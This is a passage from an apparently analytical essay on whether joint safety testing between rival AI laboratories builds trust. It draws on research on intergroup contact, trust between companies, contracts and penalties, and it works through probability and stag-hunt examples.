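Programmes that met all four conditions did not have larger effects than average, which is surprising given the experiments on single conditions. In Lowe's review, 14 in-person experiments met all four, and their average effect was slightly smaller than the average for all the experiments. Programmes that met all four and lasted at least four hours had an effect of only about 0.05 standard deviations. They include a study of Hungarian schools in which pupils sat beside a classmate of another ethnicity for several hundred hours. The study included more than two thousand pupils and detected no change in discrimination or friendship.

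More surprisingly, Clochard found that programmes with more strongly shared goals had smaller effects. Almost every research team says its programme met at least one of the conditions, so Clochard had members of the public read descriptions of the programmes and rate from 0 to 100 how far each one fulfilled each condition. Other participants then guessed the average rating, with a chance of a bonus for accuracy, and Clochard used their guesses as the measure. No programme scored above 90 on any condition. A programme that scored 10 points higher than another on common goals had an effect about 0.07σ to 0.08σ smaller, after adjustment for several other features.

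This does not contradict the cricket experiment. Lowe compared teammates with opponents in the same leagues, while Clochard compared whole programmes that differed in many other ways. Suppose that common goals always add 0.1σ to the effect of contact. Suppose also that, without them, contact improves attitudes by 0.15σ among students who are mildly suspicious of each other and has no effect among people who have recently been at war. If researchers create common goals only for the people who have been at war, they will find an effect of 0.15σ without common goals and 0.1σ with them, so common goals will seem to do harm even though they helped.

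All the programmes Clochard compared scored between 43 and 86 for common goals, so his comparison cannot show what would happen if participants had completely opposed goals. Clochard thinks a possible explanation is that moving from opposed to moderately shared goals helps a great deal, while moving from moderately to highly shared goals adds little or even does harm. He also considered whether researchers write up programmes with weak common goals only when the results are good, but the association remained after a correction for this bias. It may still be due to chance, because he tested many features on a fairly small set of studies, and ChatGPT's ratings and his own gave less consistent results.

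Fourteen experiments are also too few to detect a modest benefit from the conditions, because the effect of contact varies so much between settings (a standard deviation of about 0.1σ). If researchers compared 14 programmes that met the conditions with 14 that did not, this variation alone would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 0.04σ. The conditions would have to add more than 0.07σ, nearly doubling the usual effect, before researchers could distinguish the difference from chance. The uncertainty in each experiment's own result raises that threshold further.

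So the experiments that varied one condition are better evidence that the conditions help, while the comparisons across programmes better show that meeting them does not guarantee a large increase in trust. Laboratories have good reason to insist on equal terms and a shared aim, but little reason to expect trust to grow much as a result.

Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that Allport missed. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) names one candidate in its title, that contact must contradict what people expected of the other side. This would fit Ghosh's factory, where the Hindu workers changed their minds after seeing their Muslim colleagues work harder than expected. A laboratory that already thinks its rival's engineers are excellent will learn little from watching them do excellent work. If it doubts that the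 rival reports bad news about itself, it needs to see the rival do so.

### From the people met to the whole group

Allport's hypothesis concerns prejudice against groups. The hope is that a Hindu who comes to like one Muslim colleague will also think better of Muslims he has never met, which psychologists call generalisation. To measure it, Lowe compared outcomes about the other group in general with outcomes from the same experiments that included people the participants had met. The effects on the general outcomes were 0.14σ to 0.2σ smaller.

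That gap is large relative to an average effect of about 0.1σ, but it is uncertain. Only six experiments on contact alone, and six on contact combined with other measures, had both kinds of outcome. The outcomes may also have differed in other ways. For instance, it is easier to choose a familiar teammate than to give money to a charity. Clochard, using a wider set of studies, found that contact had only a slightly larger effect on attitudes to the people met than on attitudes to the whole group, and the effect on attitudes to the whole group was still clearly positive.

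In Salma Mousa's football experiment in Iraq, players formed relationships that outlasted the programme but had no detectable effect away from the pitch. She randomly assigned Christian players to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Lowe reports that six months after the programme ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. Mousa detected no effect on whether they went to a mixed social event, visited a restaurant in the city of Mosul or donated to a religiously mixed charity.

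The effects generalised a little further in Lowe's cricket leagues. Men from mixed teams chose about 50% more players of other castes for a future match. They also traded and made friends with men of other castes who had not been on their team, but these effects were weaker and did not extend beyond the village's social network. Similarly, two laboratories might come to trust each other about the next round of tests but not about anything else.

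Failing to generalise can be perfectly rational, since one person is weak evidence about a group. Suppose a member's reliability, on some scale, is the group's average plus a personal difference. An observer is unsure about the group's average, with a variance of 1. Members differ from the average with a variance of 3, and any one meeting gives a noisy impression, with a variance of 1. If a meeting goes 10 points better than the observer expected, the best estimate of that member rises by

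10 × (1 + 3)/(1 + 3 + 1) = 8 points,

but the best estimate of the group's average rises by only

10 × 1/(1 + 3 + 1) = 2 points.

Meeting the same person again does little to raise an observer's estimate of the group. If six meetings with one member go 10 points better than expected on average, the estimate rises by only 2.4 points, because that member may be unusual even though the noise mostly cancels out. If the observer instead meets six different members once each, with the same average result, it rises by 6 points.

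Lowe and three colleagues compared deep and broad contact by having Hindus work for six days with either the same Muslim partner or a different one each day. Working with one partner did more to build social and economic ties. Only Hindus with several partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed its behaviour towards Muslims in general.

A laboratory arranging joint work may therefore have to choose between keeping a small team together and involving more people. A small team that works with the same counterparts for months will probably form the strongest relationships, which make it easier to solve problems quickly. Rotating staff, or bringing in people from several departments, should teach each company more about the other. The evidence from Ghosh's factory suggests, however, that people who will soon move on have less reason to persist through a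 difficult start.

Someone who thinks all members of a group are alike will make the opposite mistake and draw too strong a conclusion, good or bad, from one of them. A laboratory makes this mistake if it decides a rival is safe because the rival's red-teamers are conscientious. Contact would help by showing the laboratory how much people within the rival company disagree.

### Whether partners should represent their companies

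Psychologists have proposed two remedies for weak generalisation. The first, typicality, is to arrange contact with people who seem typical of their group, so that participants cannot dismiss them as exceptions. The second, group salience, is to keep everyone aware of who belongs to which group, so that they connect a person's actions with the group. Lowe cites an experiment on typicality in which British football fans read about the Muslim player Mohamed Salah. Presenting him as typical of Muslims helped extend fans' good opinion of him to Muslims in general.

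In the 1980s, Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued against making group membership salient. They held that contact works best when people get to know one another as individuals and stop thinking in terms of groups. Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown replied that a friendship formed that way may not change the group's reputation. A further proposal is to emphasise a larger group that both sides belong to. Lowe does not think the evidence has settled the dispute, and researchers in many modern experiments have played down group membership so that participants would not guess the purpose.

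Safety researchers from rival laboratories already belong to the same wider professional community. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and may agree with each other more than with the sales staff at their own companies. This makes collaboration pleasant and probably productive, but it also makes it easy to regard a partner as an exception within the rival company. A researcher may conclude that the rival employs some admirable safety researchers but ignores them when it makes important decisions.

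Typical representatives would be product managers, executives and others whose priorities are closer to the company's overall priorities. Having participants speak officially for their employers, as students in a Model United Nations speak for countries, could make their company membership salient. Lowe suggests that format for future experiments. But official representatives tend to be guarded, and salience also makes bad impressions extend to the company, so if a representative conceals a test result, the other side will blame the company.

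Trust also needs to spread within the company that sent the participants. Most employees of a laboratory will never meet anyone from the rival's safety team and will hear about the joint work from colleagues or the news. Psychologists have found that just knowing that a member of one's own group has a close friend in another group, which they call extended contact, can improve attitudes toward that other group.

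The most hopeful large-scale evidence that trust can spread beyond the people who take part comes from a field experiment among farmers and herders in Nigeria. The researchers randomly assigned ten communities to an 18-month programme and five to a control group. In the programme, mixed committees decided how to spend $27,000 on projects such as wells, the public discussed the causes of the conflict, and leaders received help with mediation. Most residents took no direct part, yet attitudes between the groups improved and people felt safer. The researchers thought the programme's visibility had helped change what the community regarded as normal. But because the programme combined several elements and the experiment covered only 15 communities, it is impossible to tell how much contact between the groups contributed. In another experiment, a 12-week programme for Lebanese and Syrian teenagers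 had almost no effect on their parents' attitudes.

The Nigerian result is a reason for laboratories to do joint work where colleagues can see it and to let the participants make real decisions. A confidential exchange between two small teams may find just as many flaws in the models, but there is no obvious way for it to change the minds of colleagues who don't know about it.

### Trust in a contact and trust in a company

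Unlike a religion or a caste, a company has executives who can overrule everyone else. No central office decides how Hindus will behave next month, so someone who wants to know what to expect has to think about Hindus in general. But a rival could know the character of a company's average employee perfectly and still not know whether its executives will keep the company's word.

Management researchers have studied trust between companies mainly among buyers and suppliers. In *Does Trust Matter?* (1998), Akbar Zaheer, Bill McEvily and Vincenzo Perrone distinguished interpersonal trust, which a purchasing manager places in a contact at the supplier, from interorganisational trust, which the buyer's staff place in the supplier as a company. Earlier work had often treated the two as one. The researchers surveyed 107 buyer-supplier relationships in electrical equipment manufacturing and asked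 about negotiations, conflict and the supplier's performance.

The two kinds of trust were correlated but distinct. Trust in the company was linked to easier negotiations, less conflict and better performance. Once the researchers accounted for it, trust in the individual contact had little direct connection with how well the relationship worked. If this holds for laboratories, friendships between red-teamers will matter mainly to the extent that they change what each company believes about the other.

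Because the study was a survey, it cannot show that trust in a supplier's representative extends to the supplier. A good contact may improve a supplier's reputation, but a reliable supplier may also make its representatives look good, or reliable companies may hire reliable people. Buyers and suppliers also have an advantage over rival laboratories because they need each other, they trade repeatedly, and a buyer soon finds out if a delivery is late or defective. A laboratory may not find out for months, or at all, that a rival has broken a promise about training a model.

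Zaheer and colleagues offered an account of how personal trust could become organisational. The people who deal with the other company develop ways of working with it, these become routine, and newcomers learn the routine. Bart Vanneste's *From Interpersonal to Interorganisational Trust* (2016) proposed another mechanism, indirect reciprocity. An employee who receives help from someone at a partner company may repay it by helping someone else there, so cooperation spreads beyond the original pair. Both mechanisms need time and repeated dealings, so they would have little chance to work in a single exercise between a few engineers.

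### When the trusted researcher leaves or has no authority

Whether people trust a company's representative depends partly on how much freedom the company gives that person. In *Free to Be Trusted?* (2003), Perrone, Zaheer and McEvily found that suppliers' representatives trusted purchasing managers more when those managers had more autonomy. This makes sense because even honest managers cannot reliably keep their promises if they must ask permission for everything.

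Safety researchers usually have authority over how they run a test and whether they report the results accurately. They may also have some influence on whether their company fixes a flaw, but they have little over releases or the pace of development. A rival can therefore have excellent reasons to rely on their test report and still learn almost nothing about whether the company will hold back a release or slow development.

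The stag hunt from the beginning shows how little personal trust may be worth in such a case. There, slowing down made sense only if the rival was at least 2/3 likely to slow down too. Suppose that the rival's chief safety researcher is either willing to argue hard for keeping a promise to slow down, or not. If the researcher argues for it, the company will keep the promise with a probability of 60%, and otherwise with a probability of 50%. Before any joint work, the other laboratory thinks it equally likely that the researcher would or would not do so, which puts the probability that the company keeps its promise at 55%. After months of close collaboration, it is 95% sure that the researcher would. The probability rises to

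0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 50% = 59.5%,

which is still below 2/3. The collaboration has produced almost complete trust in a person and no change in what the laboratory should do. If the researcher could decide the matter alone, and would keep the promise if willing to argue for it, the same increase in personal trust would raise the probability from 50% to 95%.

Staff turnover is another weakness. Joseph Broschak's *Managers' Mobility and Market Interface* (2004), a study of advertising agencies and their clients, found that turnover among the managers who handled these relationships made the companies more likely to end them. Some of what held the companies together had depended on the managers who left, rather than on the contracts or the companies themselves.

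AI researchers change employers often, sometimes moving directly to a competitor. When a researcher leaves, the company may lose the only person a rival's engineers would call about a dangerous flaw. A rival that hires the researcher can also get better information, since the new recruit may know how the old employer really treated its safety commitments. That information goes out of date, and people who left unhappily may be too harsh. But if several respected researchers leave because they think their company has stopped listening to them, a partner that trusted the company because of them should trust it less, even if it trusts each of them as much as before.

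A laboratory can make itself less dependent on particular people by giving a partner several contacts, writing down who will respond to a reported flaw and by when, and keeping to the arrangement after the original staff leave. Commitments about releases need to come from someone who can make them binding, usually the chief executive or the board. Until those leaders have kept a promise they would have gained by breaking, a rival that likes and respects the laboratory's safety team still has to guess what the leaders will do.

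## How cooperation can deepen mistrust

Cooperation can leave partners trusting each other less than before. If a joint task fails, each side may blame the other. If a contract or a penalty makes everyone behave well, nobody finds out who would have done so anyway. One bad encounter can end a relationship before better ones correct the bad impression. A company may join a project to learn a rival's methods and leave once it has them. Partners may also get on so well that they stop criticising each other. Psychologists have tested some of these dangers in experiments. The evidence about companies learning from rivals comes mostly from business alliances, and the worry about lost criticism rests on an analogy.

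### When the joint task fails

The most famous study of cooperation between hostile groups took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team divided boys who had never met into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and had them compete in a tournament. The rivalry grew so bitter that the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes how staff at a camp brought hostile groups of boys together seven times, for activities such as films, meals and firecrackers. The boys met as equals, but they sat apart and traded insults, and the last meeting ended in a food fight. Staff then gave them a shared goal by secretly cutting off the camp's water, putting two boulders over the valve and stuffing sacking into the tap on the water tank. The thirsty boys had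 to solve the problem together. After several joint efforts of this kind, hostility fell.

*The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) shows how much the adults did to produce the conflict. Staff supplied matches for flag burning and inflated one team's scores to increase the rivalry. Sherif's student O. J. Harvey had picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive.

Harvey was trying to avoid repeating the previous year's camp in New York State, which Sherif considered a failure. The boys there had made friends before the researchers split them into teams, and they resented being separated. When a winning team praised its opponents' sportsmanship, a counsellor called the boys soft. Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one team would blame the other. A colleague who objected told Perry that the study was supposed to be like watching a rat in a maze, "but you don't push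 the rat". Both teams accused the staff of bias, and one boy found a notebook full of observations about them. The experiment never reached the reconciliation stage.

Robbers Cave is weak evidence that shared goals cure hostility, because it had no comparison group and the boys made peace at about the time the adults stopped stirring up trouble. The 1953 camp suggests that participants who feel manipulated may turn against the organisers. If a government pushed AI laboratories into joint work, they might be united mainly by their dislike of the government.

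Sherif's staff also made sure that every joint effort succeeded, so the study could not show what happens after a failure. Worchel, Andreoli and Folger (1973), in *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort*, tested both outcomes with 494 students in North Carolina. In each session, the students drew lots to form two small groups, which worked on two tasks. Some pairs of groups competed for a cash prize, some had to earn it together, and others worked independently. The researchers then merged each pair into a single group for two more tasks. A computer terminal appeared to judge the results, but the experimenter announced success or failure at random.

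Afterwards the students rated each member of the other original group from 1 (like very much) to 31 (dislike very much). The average ratings were:

| Relationship before the merger | Joint tasks succeeded | Joint tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Worked independently | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Competed | 10.3 | 19.4 |

Only students who had competed and then failed together liked the other group less than they had before the merger. Those who had competed and then succeeded improved their opinions more than anyone else, so earlier rivalry did not prevent joint work from improving relations. Failure even seemed to bring groups that had cooperated from the start closer together, since they chose more members of the other group as potential friends after failing than after succeeding. The researchers' explanation is that former competitors already thought badly of each other, so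 they had someone to blame when the work failed.

Blaming a partner can be rational, however. Suppose a joint safety test misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time if both laboratories do their best, and 60% of the time if one of them keeps its best people away. After a miss, a laboratory that thought there was a 5% chance its rival was holding back should raise that estimate to about 10%, and one that started at 50% should raise it to 67%. The miss therefore raises the more suspicious laboratory's estimate by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 for the other.

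The best reason to doubt that the experiment applies to laboratories is that the students had almost no information. They had worked together for half an hour, and the verdict appeared on the terminal without an explanation. Engineers keep records, so after a failed test they can work out who did what. They can also agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Finding many flaws in a rival's model would be a success by most technical standards, although the rival may see it as bad publicity.

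The order of tasks could matter as well. Worchel, Andreoli and Folger suggested, but did not test, that groups might be able to fail without harm once they had succeeded often enough to lose their hostility. For laboratories, this would mean starting with a modest task, such as checking that both can reproduce the same test result, before attempting a joint defence against a serious attack.

### When good conduct is compulsory

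*Doing Away with Lawyers*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, gives the example of two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting manufacturing process. If they rely on each other's word and both keep it, their chief executives have a reason to trust each other more. But if they sign a binding contract, each may assume that the other is keeping the agreement only because the contract requires it.

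In a 2002 experiment by the management researchers Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, one player received $8 and could either keep it or pass it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. When the first players heard that their partner had opted for a binding contract, all of them passed the money on. After two rounds, they heard that the partner had now rejected the contract, and the share who passed it on fell to about 40%. Among first players who never had contracts, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

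Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, since a partner who backs out of a contract halfway through gives good reason for suspicion. But if a law on AI safety expired because legislators failed to renew it, that would be no reason to suspect any particular laboratory.

Penalties seem to affect trust in a similar way. *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Daele and colleagues, 2006) found in three experiments that people who had experienced a penalty for not cooperating trusted their fellow group members less than people who had not. When trust was initially high, the penalty also undermined cooperation. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) suggests that penalties are hard to give up. Groups that already had one were more pessimistic about achieving the best joint result, and they supported keeping it whatever feedback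 they received.

Later experiments have had mixed results on whether people cooperate less after a penalty ends. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found that they did, in two experiments with both rewards and punishments. A moral appeal to cooperate worked as well as these incentives, and its effect lasted longer.

But Mizuno and Shimizu (2023), in *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts*, did not find the same harm in a pre-registered experiment with 200 students in Japan. Groups of four played a game in which each player received 20 points a round and could put some or all of them into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. Each contributed point therefore returned only half a point to the contributor, although the group as a whole earned the most if everyone gave everything. In half of the groups, players who gave fewer than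 10 points lost 12.

While the penalty was in force, players in those groups gave 14.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 in groups that never had one. After it ended, they gave 7.7, compared with 5.7. This last difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted, and the data make a large harmful effect unlikely. An earlier pre-registered experiment by Mizuno and Shimizu also found no harm.

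The findings may conflict because the groups differed in how much trust they had to lose. Mizuno and Shimizu note that their unpunished groups gave only 28% of their points in the second half of the game, whereas those in Chen, Pillutla and Yao's experiment gave about 50%. Mulder and colleagues likewise found less cooperation only where trust had been high. If this explanation is right, companies that already distrust each other have less to lose from binding rules than those that trust each other.

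Penalties can also be very useful while they last. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated a well-known 2006 experiment, this time with 1,008 participants at seven research sites. In the original, groups whose members could punish each other outgrew and outperformed groups without punishment. The replication supported the value of such punishment, according to *Examining how cooperation benefits from peer-punishment* (2023).

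Both sets of results make sense if constraints stop new trust from forming but leave existing trust intact. Suppose a laboratory thinks its rival is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. Without constraints, a principled rival keeps a costly safety promise 90% of the time and an opportunistic rival does so 40% of the time, so the chance that the promise will be kept is 65%. If the rival keeps it, the laboratory should become 69% confident that the rival is principled, and the chance that the rival will keep its next promise rises to 75%.

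Now suppose that a heavy fine makes principled companies keep the promise 99% of the time and opportunistic ones 95% of the time. The laboratory can rely on its rival much more while the fine is in place, but seeing the rival comply raises its confidence that the rival is principled only from 50% to 51%. If the fine then disappears, the chance that the rival will keep its next promise is about 65.5%, just short of the 2/3 that makes slowing down worthwhile in the stag hunt. The laboratory would therefore not slow down, although it would have done so if it had seen the rival keep a voluntary promise instead of obeying a law.

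*Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations and found that those with more formal contracts tended to have more trust. Contracts and trust together were associated with better performance and less opportunism. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that contracts crowd out trust, but it doesn't show that contracts create trust. Companies that trust each other may take on larger projects, which need longer contracts.

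The effect also depends on what a contract says. In *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) used more than 150,000 pages of files to study 102 disputes between companies, all handled by a law firm in Western Europe. They distinguished control clauses, which guard against cheating by a partner, from coordination clauses, which organize the work. They also distinguished trust in a partner's competence from trust in its goodwill, which covers what are elsewhere called benevolence and integrity.

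Companies with more control clauses in their contracts tended to trust each other's competence more but each other's goodwill less, and on balance they were less willing to continue working together. Companies with more coordination clauses tended to have more trust in competence and to be more willing to continue. In an earlier study, for example, a software supplier frustrated its customer by taking a long time over apparently minor changes. Their next contract described the whole system, so both could see how much work a late change would cause, and the customer no longer had to wonder whether the supplier was incompetent.

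All 102 relationships had ended up in dispute, and companies may write more control clauses when they already doubt a partner. Still, the distinction is useful for laboratories. An agreement about which version of a model to test, who answers questions and how soon the model's owner must respond to a reported flaw should cause little offence. Penalties for misusing the results may also be necessary, but a laboratory should not expect them to make its rival seem better-intentioned.

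People also differ in how they react to contracts and regulations. Robbins (2016), in *When Social Constraints Increase Trust*, surveyed about 2,800 people in the United States on how far they would trust a hypothetical car mechanic or fellow student. Contracts and regulations increased trust among those who tended to attribute good conduct to circumstances. Among those who attributed it to character, they had little or no effect and did not reduce trust. Executives who think every company follows its incentives may therefore welcome binding rules, while researchers who care about their counterparts' motives may find them less reassuring.

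Laboratories can get around this problem by doing more than the rules require, or by acting before a rule exists. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, so they learned more about its intentions than they would have if the law had required it.

### When one bad encounter ends the relationship

Unpleasant contact with another group seems to do more harm than pleasant contact does good. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 samples totalling 152,985 people. Pleasant contact was associated with less prejudice and unpleasant contact with more, and the association was stronger for unpleasant contact. The difference was particularly large where people could choose whether to have contact and wanted to avoid it.

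Paolini and colleagues explain this partly by what people do after a bad experience. Someone who enjoys meeting a member of another group will probably meet more of them and form a varied picture of the group, while someone who has a bad time stays away and never learns that the meeting was unusual. This can happen even if people aren't especially sensitive to bad news.

Suppose a rival is a decent partner with whom 70% of joint exercises go well, and a laboratory quits after the first bad one. The laboratory then has a 30% chance of leaving after a single exercise, having seen only a bad result. If both laboratories committed to five exercises, the chance that all five would go badly with the same partner is only about 0.2%, and the chance that at least three would is 16%.

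There are good reasons not to be too alarmed by this. People report far more pleasant than unpleasant contact in everyday life, so many small benefits may outweigh a few larger harms. Field tests that followed people over time have produced mixed results, and Friehs and colleagues found no reliable link between unpleasant contact and later colder attitudes in their stricter models. Part of the association may exist because hostile people have, or remember, more unpleasant encounters.

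Laboratories should agree on several rounds before the first one begins. A company that can leave at any time will be most tempted to do so just after its rival has published something embarrassing about it, which is also when it has the most to learn from another round. If the companies make this commitment voluntarily, they also avoid some of the problems with compulsion.

Randomised experiments have occasionally found harm too, but they differ in which outcome worsened and in the comparison group. The experiment at the youth camps in West Bengal compared boys in teams of five Hindus and five Muslims with boys in teams of eight Hindus and two Muslims. Lowe reports that boys with more teammates of the other religion were 0.22σ less willing to play with a stranger of that religion. The decline came mainly from the Hindus. All the boys in this comparison had some contact, so it measures the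 effect of more contact.

In the 12-week programme for Lebanese and Syrian teenagers mentioned earlier, Mousa and colleagues compared mixed classes with classes of a single nationality. Two weeks after the programme ended, teenagers from the mixed classes expressed less prejudice than the others. However, they were 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture, mostly because fewer Lebanese went. The researchers suggest that the participants had had enough contact for the time being. If so, engineers who skip a rival's workshop after months of joint testing may be tired rather than hostile.

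The third case, from Nigeria, is not really one of contact backfiring. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren gave Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some with a single religion. Four to six weeks later, men from the single-religion classes favoured their own religion more, when giving away money, than men who had taken no class. They gave more to both religions, but the increase was larger for their own. Paluck, Green and Green point out that men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes only because discrimination had risen in the single-religion group.

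This matters for any attempt to measure the effect of joint work. If a laboratory compares engineers who tested a rival's model with engineers on an all-company safety team, the second group may have grown more loyal to its employer. The joint work would then appear to build trust even if it had only kept trust from falling. Across five experiments, Lowe found no general tendency for contact within a group to do harm, but a third set of employees with no new project would show whether it had done so here.

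The number and relative size of the groups may also matter. Lowe cites a study of an Indonesian resettlement programme in which people integrated more in communities with many small ethnic groups than in those with a few large ones. In another study, German students showed the most bias when immigrants made up about half of their peers. These settings are very different from AI companies, but the findings offer a modest reason to include several laboratories in an exercise rather than two equal teams.

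### When rivals race to learn

A company may cooperate with a rival to compete better. Gary Hamel's *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances* (1991) examined nine alliances in detail and found that partners often had competitive as well as cooperative aims. Some absorbed their partner's skills much better than others, and as they learned, they needed the partner less and gained bargaining power over it. How much a company learned depended on whether it intended to learn, how openly its partner worked and how ready its own staff were to absorb new skills. Hamel also warned against judging an alliance's success by how long it lasts, since a company may leave because it has got what it wanted.

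In *The Dynamics of Learning Alliances* (1998), Tarun Khanna, Ranjay Gulati and Nitin Nohria distinguished the common benefits of an alliance, which partners get from jointly applying what they learn, from the private benefits that one company gets by using its partner's knowledge elsewhere in its business. They theorized that the more important the private benefits are relative to the common ones, the more the partners race to learn first.

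Suppose two laboratories work together, and each gives up 2 units of value a month in staff time and exposed secrets. Each gains 1 unit a month from the joint safety findings and another 3 from studying the other's methods, until it has nothing useful left to learn. While a laboratory is still learning, it gains a net 2 units a month. Once it has finished, it would lose 1 unit a month by staying, so it leaves. The slower learner has then exposed its secrets without getting as much in return. If the joint findings were worth 3 units a month instead of 1, both laboratories would have a reason to stay after they had finished learning.

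Each laboratory can foresee that its partner might learn what it wants and then leave. It may therefore start to hide things from its partner, which will notice and do the same. Trust increases the risk because a laboratory that trusts its rival shows it more. Even if a laboratory left for an innocent reason, such as a budget cut, its partner could suspect that it had joined to spy and had got what it wanted.

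Safety work should suffer less from this than ordinary research alliances, because its common benefits are large. If a rival's model is less likely to cause a disaster, every laboratory gains, including those that get no credit. But some safety work also reveals or improves capabilities. Testers with access to an unreleased model learn how good it is, and a method that makes agents obey instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell. Laboratories can limit the private benefits by letting visitors run tests without seeing the training methods, having an outside body hold the most sensitive results, and keeping people who design new models off the testing team. However, testers with less access may miss more problems.

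Contracts and trust may offer little protection against this danger. *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances* combined data on more than 15,000 alliances. Contracts worked best when partners were fairly predictable but the wider market was not. When both were very unpredictable, contracts harmed performance. Trust helped most when partners were unpredictable and the market was stable, and it lost much of its value as the market became less stable. AI laboratories face unpredictable rivals in an unpredictable industry. They can do little about the industry, but verification could make their rivals predictable enough for contracts to help.

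### When partners become too friendly to criticise

Friendly relations can harm people outside them. Some psychologists worry that pleasant contact with a more powerful group makes disadvantaged people less inclined to demand change. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (2023) tested this in 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. People with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07), took slightly less collective action (−0.06) and gave slightly less support to policies to repair past wrongs (−0.07).

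These associations are very small. If half the people had a lot of contact and half perceived a lot of injustice, a correlation of −0.07 would mean that 46.5% of those with a lot of contact perceived a lot of injustice, compared with 53.5% of the others. Between 25% and 36% of the studies, depending on the outcome, found an association in the opposite direction.

Pleasant contact may not cause even this small difference. People who have suffered unpleasant contact, such as insults or discrimination, support change more. Once the researchers accounted for unpleasant contact, pleasant contact was no longer associated with perceived injustice, collective action or support for reparative policies. People with friendlier relations may have complained less because the other group had treated them better.

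The idea that friendly laboratories might criticise each other less rests only on analogy. Anthropic and OpenAI are not disadvantaged groups, and each has a commercial reason to point out the other's faults. But the public benefits from that rivalry, because a competitor has the expertise to spot a misleading safety claim and a motive to say so, and few outsiders have both. If joint work made laboratories more polite, the companies might trust each other more and face less scrutiny.

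Self-interest is probably a greater danger than affection when rival laboratories evaluate each other. A laboratory that wants to keep its access to a rival's models has a reason to soften a harsh report, and two laboratories that will publish findings about each other can both gain by being gentle, even if they dislike each other intensely. Outsiders could easily mistake this leniency for trust.

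The limited record so far does not suggest that joint testing stops laboratories from criticising each other. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were still quarrelling in public the year after their companies tested each other's models. But a quarrel between chief executives is a poor guide to what testers leave out of a report. A better check would be to give a rival laboratory and an independent evaluator the same access to the same model, then compare the flaws they publish. If the rival consistently reported fewer serious flaws, and its private notes showed that it had found the rest, the partners would have become too comfortable with each other to report candidly.

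### Compulsory meetings and compulsory good behaviour

Forced cooperation can improve people's opinions of the other group. Worchel, Andreoli and Folger's students had no say in the merger of their groups, and opinions improved in five of the six conditions. The factory workers in West Bengal and the recruits in Norway could not choose their colleagues either, and some of their opinions of the other group improved. Paolini and colleagues found that bad experiences did more damage where people were free to avoid contact. Making people take part may still do harm that these studies could not detect, because none of them gave the same joint task to volunteers and to people who had no choice.

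Organisers could have avoided much of the harm through better design. The North Carolina students got no explanation for their failure, and the adults at Sherif's camps provoked the boys they were supposed to observe. A learning race also depends largely on design, specifically on how much partners can see and what they still have to gain once they have seen it.

Compulsory cooperation does the most damage to trust when the law dictates how well laboratories cooperate as well as whether they do. A government could require laboratories to test each other's models and still leave them ways to earn trust, such as reporting flaws unasked, answering awkward questions quickly or offering a model before the deadline. If the law prescribed all of that too, the tests might be better, but a laboratory would learn little about how its rival would act without the law. This would matter most if the law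 later lapsed, because the laboratories would then have to decide how far to rely on each other with hardly any evidence of goodwill, despite years of joint work.

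## What working together reveals about a rival

Joint work can build trust between two laboratories by giving each of them evidence about how the other behaves, even if their engineers dislike each other. The evidence is most useful when an untrustworthy company would have acted differently. Nuclear weapons laboratories offer the closest historical test, because American weapons scientists worked with Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts while their governments remained deeply suspicious of each other. The scientists learned a great deal, but the programmes with Russia and China both ended in political quarrels that the scientists could not control.

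### How much an action reveals

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is trustworthy, and it proposes a cheap joint exercise. Each company will run a few safety tests on products the other already sells, and both will issue a press release. A trustworthy rival would join 95% of the time. An untrustworthy one would join 85% of the time, because it wants the publicity. If the rival joins, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance that it is trustworthy at

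(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 53%.

The laboratory has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the exercise is costly, so that a trustworthy rival would join 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one only 20%. If the rival joins, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 80%.

If trustworthy rivals always slow down and untrustworthy ones never do, only the costly exercise raises the laboratory's confidence that its rival will slow down above the 2/3 it needed in the slow-or-race example.

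A refusal lowers the chance that a rival is trustworthy to 25% after the easy exercise and to 20% after the demanding one. Easy exercises are therefore better at exposing the few companies that will not do even the minimum than at identifying trustworthy ones. With a demanding exercise, a laboratory will misjudge some trustworthy rivals, since a fifth of them decline for reasons of their own.

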